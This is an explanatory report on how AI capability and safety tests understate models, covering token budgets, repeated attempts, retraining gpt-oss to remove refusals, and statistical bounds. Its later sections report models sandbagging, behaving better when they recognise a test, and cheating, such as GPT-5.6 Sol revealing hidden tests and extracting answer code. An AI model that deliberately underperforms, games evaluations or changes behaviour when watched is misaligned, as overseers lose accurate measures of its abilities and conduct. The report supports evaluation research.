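Testers nearly always cap how much a model may write, read or spend on a task, because a failing run could otherwise go on indefinitely. They usually set the cap in tokens, which are fragments of text roughly the size of a short word. Until late 2025 the caps did little harm, because most models got stuck early and did no better with a bigger budget.

In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models solved more hacking tasks when given larger token budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on private tasks with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points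 to the success rate. An average run at the full budget cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect in time horizons, defined here as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14. If a policy set its threshold at one working day, these models would fall below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

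A token cap affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. A human expert takes about 20 hours to break into a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap therefore stops models from finishing the tasks that distinguish a dangerous model from a merely useful one. It also makes progress look slower than it is. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget.

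AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% on two simulated networks, with no plateau. The increase required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, so it would not be difficult for an attacker.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in the series it uses to track progress, and acknowledges that this artificially lowers success rates. Without the cap, models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps the test from saturating by widening the elicitation gap, which is reasonable for following a trend over time but would be very unsuitable for ruling out a danger.

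A larger inference budget doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and compared the usual budget with a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
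| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on FrontierMath is an average over models that differed widely, on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks can mislead, because testers there already allow millions of tokens, so the comparison leaves out gains made at lower budgets. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. HealthBench is the real exception, since its score barely changed when its token budget grew more than 600-fold.

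AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar contrast within cybersecurity: larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but barely helped on a defensive benchmark where models investigate security records. On the defensive tasks, the larger budgets often went to more searches after the model had overlooked the crucial field. A developer who wants to justify a low budget cap therefore needs to show that the score has stopped rising on the tasks in question, because a plateau on medical conversations is not evidence of a plateau on hacking.

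### Repeated attempts

A user who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its chance of solving a given task at least once is slightly better than even after 35 attempts and about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) after 100. A developer who allowed one attempt per task would report a score of about 2%, and most readers would conclude that the model can't do these tasks.

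The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which a low average score does not guarantee. A model may score 2 out of 100 because it has a 2% chance on every task, or because it always solves the same two tasks and never the other 98. In the second case, a hundred attempts at the test would still solve only those two tasks. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, which testers can tell apart only by repeating the test.

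Repeated attempts also matter only if the user can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once whether an attempt worked. A novice who receives 100 explanations of why a cell culture died, two of them correct, is hardly better off than with a single explanation, because they would have to test them in the laboratory to find a correct one.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers to Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether each answer was right. Repetition added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what a user would get, because it counts a question as solved if any of the answers was right, and a user wouldn't know which one to believe. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) calls this obstacle a "verification gap", meaning that models produce right answers among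 their attempts more often than they pick them out.

A test of hacking should allow many attempts and count a success on any of them, while a test of laboratory advice to novices can reasonably allow far fewer. Using the same number for every danger would make the hacking test too lenient or the biology test too strict.

### Further training and missing refusals

The most thorough method is to change the model itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before releasing it in August 2025 as an open-weight model that anyone could retrain. They specified the adversary in advance as someone with technical expertise, relevant data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain a model but couldn't build one like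 gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, without damaging its general ability, and then trained it further in each field. On one biology test, refusals had hidden much of what the model could do. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. The retrained model scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%.

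On other biology tests the improvement was smaller, and the model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. In simulated networks, it solved nothing without hints.

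Repeated attempts helped a little. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-funded group searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The retrained version of gpt-oss mostly scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either. The company then released gpt-oss.

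This is about as close as published work comes to a negative elicitation gap. Few criminals have OpenAI's training methods, and the researchers had reason to believe their effort exceeded that of most users. But the company was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited and their harnesses were simple. The ARC-AGI-3 results a year later suggest the simple harnesses were the more serious weakness. The weights have also been public since 2025, so today's users can combine them with any method published since.

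### Whose effort should the testers match?

Elicitation can serve two purposes, and a developer may succeed at one while failing at the other. Testers may act as a human adversary would, to find out how much a person could get out of the model by prompting it, giving it tools or retraining it. Or they may try to estimate the limits of what the model itself would do in use, where unfamiliar situations could bring out behaviour that the test did not. The second purpose is harder to achieve, partly because a model might deliberately underperform.

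Using testers to stand in for a human adversary relies on three assumptions. One is that the testers are at least as capable as the people they represent, which can mostly be judged by comparing numbers and skills. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and better qualified than any group of lone terrorists. The team can't match the entire open-source community, but it can read whatever that community publishes, and a lone terrorist would mostly rely on the same publications.

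The comparison also assumes that conditions stay the same. A team that matched its adversaries in January may not match them in June if someone has released a better harness, so the developer has to repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating them is useful only if the developer can still act on the results. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't do either to copies that other people hold because the weights were published or stolen.

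Critics of demanding tests might object that there is no limit to how far a test can understate what a model can do. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. An adversary with enough money could also train the missing skill into almost any model, or build a new one. If testers had to consider every possible method, every model would fail, and the test couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

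The objection is correct about unlimited elicitation, which is why the formula refers to relevant users. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A rule can name a class of user and require testers to match that user's abilities and resources. Testers standing in for a novice interested in pathogens would use public tools and published harnesses, but not the expertise to spot one right answer among a hundred. Testers standing in for a criminal group looking for software flaws would make hundreds of attempts. A state or a rich company could also retrain the model, though it may need the model's help less.

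Specifying which user testers must match reduces the required effort less than developers might hope, because many elicitation methods cost very little. It is plausible that realistic attackers won't pay for a training run costing millions of dollars, but that argument is much weaker for a $10 run that requires no special skill, or for a harness that is free online. As tokens get cheaper, a hobbyist may be able to afford next year what only a government would pay for this year. Testers who aim to match an attacker with little money should at least match what that attacker will be able to afford while the model remains on sale.

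There is also no agreed unit of effort. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) observed that evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" or to establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should start below the level of ability considered hazardous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because the gains measured above vary so widely. More compute added 0.3 points on one benchmark and almost 12 on another, while a change of harness added 37. In the laboratory example, the buffer between 30 solved tasks and the threshold of 50 would easily cover the first two gains but not the third.

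### Old models and weak methods in published research

Regulators and legislators also learn what AI can do from academic studies, which have a wider version of the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

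The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The shortfall was growing by about four points a year. Its exact size is uncertain because most papers don't include a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median shortfall was only 3.52 points. Both figures show models falling behind, but the 10.45-point estimate is not very reliable.

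Most of this compares two different models, so strictly speaking it is not an elicitation gap as defined above. The audit also found weaknesses in method. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was switched on. Such weaknesses can add up. If nine choices each left a model with 90% of its ability, and the effects were independent, the study would show 39% of what the model could do. In practice the choices interact, and one may make up for another, so the 39% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

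About half of the abstracts (52.5%, after correction for errors in classification) drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular model tested. A finding that "AI cannot troubleshoot a virology experiment" may therefore mean that an outdated model couldn't do so without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies, and they caution that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth". Some of the negative findings would presumably hold up in a test with a better model and harness. Until somebody runs that test, a developer can't use those findings as evidence that a new model is safe to release.

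## What if the model underperforms on purpose, recognises the test or cheats?

The gaps discussed so far between test scores and a model's real ability come from testers choosing a poor harness, a small budget or an old model. The model's behaviour can also make a score misleading. It may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. It may recognise the test (evaluation awareness) and behave differently from how it would with real users. Or it may cheat, for instance by finding the answer key instead of solving the task.

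Sandbagging does the most harm in capability evaluations, where a low score allows the developer to release the model. Evaluation awareness mainly harms propensity evaluations, because testers can't learn how a model behaves unobserved if it knows it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because of the test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Cheating inflates capability scores. Although scores that are too low are the main worry, cheating may also leave a result that means very little, because testers who notice it have to decide how to count it.

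### Abilities locked behind a password

*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that testers can measure sandbagging only against a model's true ability, which they may not know. This makes sandbagging hard to study in ordinary models, so researchers build models with a known hidden ability and check whether the usual methods reveal it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters to do their best only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, each model imitated a much weaker one. The hidden abilities included writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. The team then tried to recover these abilities through further training (fine-tuning) without the password.

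On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually recovered the hidden ability in others too, even when each subject had its own password. Examples written by a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability, however many the team used. This is a problem when testing for dangerous skills, because a model may have a hidden ability that no human can demonstrate well.

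The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weaker model and rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with two less demanding methods: prompting, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. It tested them on password-locked models and on a new kind of model whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability of both kinds. Steering failed, but an earlier version of the paper reported that it worked, so the evidence on steering is rather unsettled. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind. The paper recommends fine-tuning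 wherever possible, but outside testers can't do this if the developer only lets them send prompts.

A model that hides an ability without being deliberately trained to may be harder to unlock than the models Greenblatt and colleagues studied. Their models followed a simple rule about a password, whereas a real model might hide an ability in some situations and not others, for reasons nobody chose. The team had also just trained the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to recover. They had trained the weak models to copy that skill, and the models did so badly but well enough for reinforcement learning to improve on. A real model's ordinary answers might show no trace of the skill. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though all of them eventually unlocked.

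These differences all suggest that the password results are optimistic. But ordinary models get no training in sandbagging consistently, so they may do it clumsily or only some of the time.

OpenAI's o3 provides some evidence of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a question-and-answer test in which the model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing the ability being tested or not being deployed. Nobody gives it a goal or tells it to underperform. The released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training, and OpenAI thinks the threatened consequences were at least part of the reason. A real capability test needn't mention such consequences, but a model may have read about them elsewhere.

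One way to catch sandbagging comes from psychologists who test whether patients are feigning an impairment. On questions with four options, somebody who knows nothing should get about 25% right. Somebody who scores far below that must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform. It failed because the models favoured a particular position in the list of options, whatever answer was there, instead of picking out wrong answers. A normal-looking score therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, although an odd preference for one position is worth investigating.

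### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models where each had come from. They chose up to five questions per model, because wording that worked on one model could fail on another. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its other models.

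These figures depend somewhat on the choice of real transcripts. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models, and which model appeared in the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The study also doesn't show how often a model thinks about tests unprompted.

OpenAI's metagaming study examined what models write in their reasoning without being asked. It tracked o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the rise did not come from o3 learning to recognise familiar ones.

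The same remark never appeared on capability tests. This is only partly reassuring for the main purpose of pre-deployment testing, because broader reasoning about graders and rewards increased on those tests too. In the question-and-answer test described above, talk of evaluation increased when a high score would block deployment, but not when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would block it. The model apparently thought more about the test when it had a reason to score badly.

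System cards give very different figures for stated awareness. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The evaluations may differ, and training affects whether a model mentions its suspicions, so the lower figure doesn't show that newer models are worse at spotting tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that stated awareness in an open model rose in one training stage, collapsed in the next and rose again in the third. About three more weeks of training in the third stage roughly doubled it.

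A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on reading models' internal representations, which found signs of recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 16% of a test of destructive programming and under 1% of real conversations. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one.

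### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model may output "this looks like a test" and then behave as it would have anyway. To find out whether recognising the test affects behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

In their 2025 study of scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI altered the model's reasoning about being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) explains that covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed this reasoning and decreased when they inserted it. So part of the good behaviour they had measured depended on the model believing it was in a test.

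The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal sense of being tested led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offered two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest, or it may use the thought that it is being tested to spot suspicious requests, in which case it would be just as cautious with real requests for misuse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

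Even a moderate drop in scheming when a model recognises a test can reverse a safety conclusion. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer's limit is 10%, so the model passes. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. The 20-point figure is hypothetical, but a drop of more than five points would put the real rate above the limit. More runs of the same test wouldn't help, because they would only measure the 5% more precisely. The developer needs to compare how the model behaves in conditions that look like a test and in conditions that look like ordinary use.

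Comparisons between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use are getting harder to set up as models improve at telling the two apart. For Claude Opus 4.8, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic relied partly on trial use inside the company and on simulated environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model being tested appeared to recognise the evaluation.

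Capability results are less affected than behavioural results when a model recognises the test. If a model solves 60 of the 100 laboratory tasks without cheating, it has shown that it can solve them, even if it knew it was being tested.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating spoiled its score

Cheating doesn't always change a score much. In one run of BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. But Anthropic had missed three further unintended solutions, and correcting for them only lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

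Cheating made a much larger difference to METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later face, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

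The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

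In the laboratory test, the way testers count cheating can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a model solves 30 tasks honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 45. Counting cheating as failure gives a score of 30%, below the 50% threshold, while counting it as success gives 55%, above the threshold. Leaving out the tasks it cheated on gives 30 out of 75, or 40%.

None of the three treatments shows whether the model could have done the tasks honestly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't, although it never tried, while counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it avoided. (Some of the cheating shows skill at exploiting software, which might well count in a hacking test.) Leaving the attempts out would work if they were spread evenly over the tasks, but for Sol it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.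 The 270-hour figure is also far above the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR therefore considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out the uncertainty about how to treat cheating.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That seems reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI's own results and on the assumption that progress didn't suddenly jump. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

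METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how much models cheat, so more careful test design can reduce cheating, though it is unlikely to eliminate it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every model they tested exploited loopholes in most of eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models did this.

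METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would therefore worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Can a behavioural test ever set an upper limit?

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests can never show that a model lacks an ability unless the testers assume it is cooperating. The argument starts from what an evaluator can perceive. Suppose a judge sends a model a worked solution and asks for an equivalent one, but reads only the final digit. One model can detect whether the reasoning is valid and another detects only the digit, but both can send the same reply every time, so the judge can't tell them apart.

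A model that misreads an 8 as a 3 can't fake the ability to distinguish two solutions that differ only in that digit. It has to give both the same reply, so the judge will mark one of them wrong. A stronger model that sees the difference can still ignore it and appear weaker than it is.

If a second judge read the reasoning, a cooperative model could show that it can detect flaws. But a model hiding this ability could keep replying as if it saw only the digit, and both judges would conclude that it saw nothing else. If its replies match a weaker model's exactly, no further question will distinguish the two. In the laboratory test, a model that solves 30 tasks might be able to solve only those 30, or it might be able to solve 80 and be imitating a weaker model.

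This conclusion follows, but it depends on the model imitating a weaker one exactly. Mahran proves that suitable replies exist, but a real model might not be able to find them. It would have to know which tasks the weaker model fails and what mistakes that model makes, then reproduce them every time. Even so, a slip wouldn't necessarily expose it, because testers need to know how an honest weak model answers before they can recognise one that is pretending.

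The theory also assumes that models keep no memory between questions and either detect a difference between inputs or don't, whereas real models are noisier. It concerns telling inputs apart, which takes less ability than doing a task. As Mahran acknowledges, a language model that can copy its prompt already tells every prompt apart, so its wrong answers show a lack of competence, which the theory covers much less. The central point hardly needs the mathematics, because nobody who sees only replies can distinguish two models that give identical ones.

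More importantly, the argument shows only that concealment is possible, not how likely it is. Most people would accept the assumption that a small model that fails every laboratory task is cooperating. That assumption needs more support when a model is good at recognising tests and has deliberately underperformed before.

Fine-tuning is one way to support it. Mahran accepts that retraining falls outside the theorem, because it produces a different model that may no longer conceal anything. Adding random noise to a model's weights works similarly. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the underlying skill, which would raise the score. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues in which scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where the model was told to underperform. Where the model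 was not told to underperform but found a reason to, the evidence came from one model and included two runs on 30 arithmetic problems.

Probes of a model's internal representations can also help. A probe can show that the model distinguishes valid from flawed reasoning, but one that finds nothing may have missed the signal. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model can write it to hide what it is doing. In another study that Mahran cites, models followed instructions to sandbag while a second model checked their reasoning and answers. The checker wrongly approved 2–6% of successful sandbagging attempts when the models didn't know they were being checked, and 16–36% when they did and tried to hide the sandbagging.

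Developers can also compare a model with its predecessors and with earlier versions of itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company generally tests several snapshots during training and considers the trend as well as the final result. If a model's general ability kept rising while its score on dangerous biology stayed flat, testers would have reason to look for sandbagging. The same card reports that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. These comparisons make sandbagging harder to hide because the model would have to keep its scores plausible at every stage, but they work only if at least some of the earlier scores reflected the model's real ability.

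## What does a passed test certify?

Suppose the model that solved 30 of the 100 laboratory tasks cooperated fully and didn't cheat. Its score is below the threshold of 50, so it has passed. Before the developer can conclude that the model is safe to release without stronger safeguards, six further things have to be true:

1. The developer's list of harms includes every harm that matters.
2. The tasks are a good stand-in for the skill whose absence currently stops a novice.
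3. The testers got as much out of the model as any relevant user could.
4. The test was long enough that luck didn't decide the result.
5. Customers will get the same system that the testers examined.
6. Users, tools and circumstances will stay close to those of the test.

The score and the number of tasks only help show whether the result was due to luck. Each of the other premises needs its own evidence. A developer who is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and whose doubts are independent, can be only about 74% sure that all six are true. If any premise is false, the test no longer shows that the model is harmless, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

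### Missing harms and misleading tasks

Evaluators can test only for harms they have thought of. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect evaluators to overlook some, partly because models learn so differently from people. For example, a language model that has also learned from genomic data might notice a biological threat that human experts have missed. Barnett and Thiergart had already argued in *Declare and Justify* that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their tests.

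If the developer's list leaves out a harm, the result on the 30 solved tasks is still correct, but it doesn't cover that harm. The omission can't be detected from the result, and a longer or harder laboratory test wouldn't reveal it either.

Poorly chosen tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, Barnett and Thiergart would expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from it, so the score may not predict how well the model would help with one. It is reassuring when a model fails tasks that are easier than the real work, as with the virology quiz, but a model that fails harder or merely different tasks can still be useful to a criminal. The laboratory tasks might require a complete diagnosis in one answer, for instance, while a real novice would try a suggestion,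 see what happened and come back with another question. One simple check is to give the tasks to people. If trained virologists score no better than novices, the tasks don't measure the skill the developer is worried about.

### A limit on what, and for whom?

A score of 30 sets a lower bound on the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it can't also set an upper bound, because testers can't tell from a model's behaviour whether they have drawn out everything it can do. They note that the model might score higher with better tools, with further training, or by learning from the prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous job may learn what it lacks from material the user supplies. In the laboratory test, one good manual might turn a fair number of the 70 failures into successes.

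They also accept that evaluators could in principle assess how far people might misuse an existing model, if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. The two claims are compatible, because an assessment of misuse only has to cover the relevant users. Professional testers can plausibly match a novice, but they can only guess at a state's resources and methods. The testers' advantage also depends on computer security, because anyone who steals the model's parameters can retrain it as the testers can.

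The limit on what people can achieve doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no tester found, and testers can't train it to display a skill that no human can demonstrate. The score of 30 could therefore support the claim that a novice won't get expert help from the model, but it gives much less support to the claim that the model couldn't do the work itself if it tried.

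Barnett and Thiergart think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or draw out too little of what models can do. They cite a case from 2024 in which a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting one kind of software flaw from 5% to 71%. That case and the more recent ARC-AGI-3 results show that testers can miss a great deal, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens across the tests developers use for release decisions.

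### The interval around 30 out of 100

Luck is the easiest of the six to deal with. A model that solves 30 of these tasks might solve 26 or 35 of another 100 drawn from the same pool. The usual way to express this is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to samples of a model's output. Write X for the number of tasks solved and p for the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind. The ends of the 95% interval are the two rates at which the observed result would only just be plausible:

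P(X ≤ 30, if p = upper end) = 0.025

P(X ≥ 30, if p = lower end) = 0.025

The estimated range for the model's success rate is 21% to 40%. The upper end is ten points below the 50% threshold, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the pass. The model could have solved up to 39 tasks and the range would still have been below 50%.

The interval accounts only for errors due to luck. Suppose again that users with a better harness can get the same model to solve 55 tasks. Their interval runs from 45% to 65% and doesn't overlap with the developer's. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the model under different conditions. If the developer ran 1,000 tasks and the model solved 300, the developer's interval would shrink to between 27% and 33%, but it would still underestimate what those users could get the model to do.

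### No failures in 520 attempts

In a test of safeguards or propensities, the developer usually hopes for no harmful replies at all. A clean result still leaves some rate of failure open. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

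(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a statistical bound called the rule of three to AdvBench, a widely cited public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives no harmful reply to any of them could still have a harm rate of up to 3/520, or about 0.58% (0.57% by the exact formula). At that rate, ten million similar requests would produce about 58,000 harmful replies. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 58,000.

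The developer would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million. Deployed models process billions of requests a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three gives a limit but doesn't tell a regulator how much more confident to be after a clean result. Kaur, whose preprint comes from the research group of the security firm APIsec, approaches this by comparing two possibilities. Either the model gives a harmful reply at rate p, or it does so at half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it at the higher rate, divided by the chance of getting it at the lower one:

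Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model has the higher rate are the old odds multiplied by Λ. With p at 1% and 138 prompts, Λ is about one half, so a clean result halves the odds. With 458 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were. A regulator who started at even odds would then put the chance of the higher rate at about 9%, while one who started at ten to one in favor of it would now be at even odds.

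| Higher harm rate (p) | Clean prompts for a twofold update | For a tenfold update | For a hundredfold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How much a passed test must raise the odds that a model is safe depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, a pass must raise those odds by a factor of 100. AdvBench has too few prompts to do that, even at a harm rate of 1%.

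Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the strongest result in the model's favour is a clean one, so the ceiling depends on how many prompts the budget allows. If it allows 100,000 and the harm occurs once in 100,000 requests, a clean result reduces the odds by a factor of only about 1.65. Relabelling or combining the results afterwards can't raise the ceiling. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

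Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The figures depend on comparing each harm rate with half that rate. If a 1% harm rate were compared with 0.01% instead of 0.5%, 70 clean prompts would be enough for a twofold update and 232 for a tenfold one. But even comparing the higher rate with zero only roughly halves the numbers in the table, which doesn't help much when they run to hundreds of thousands.

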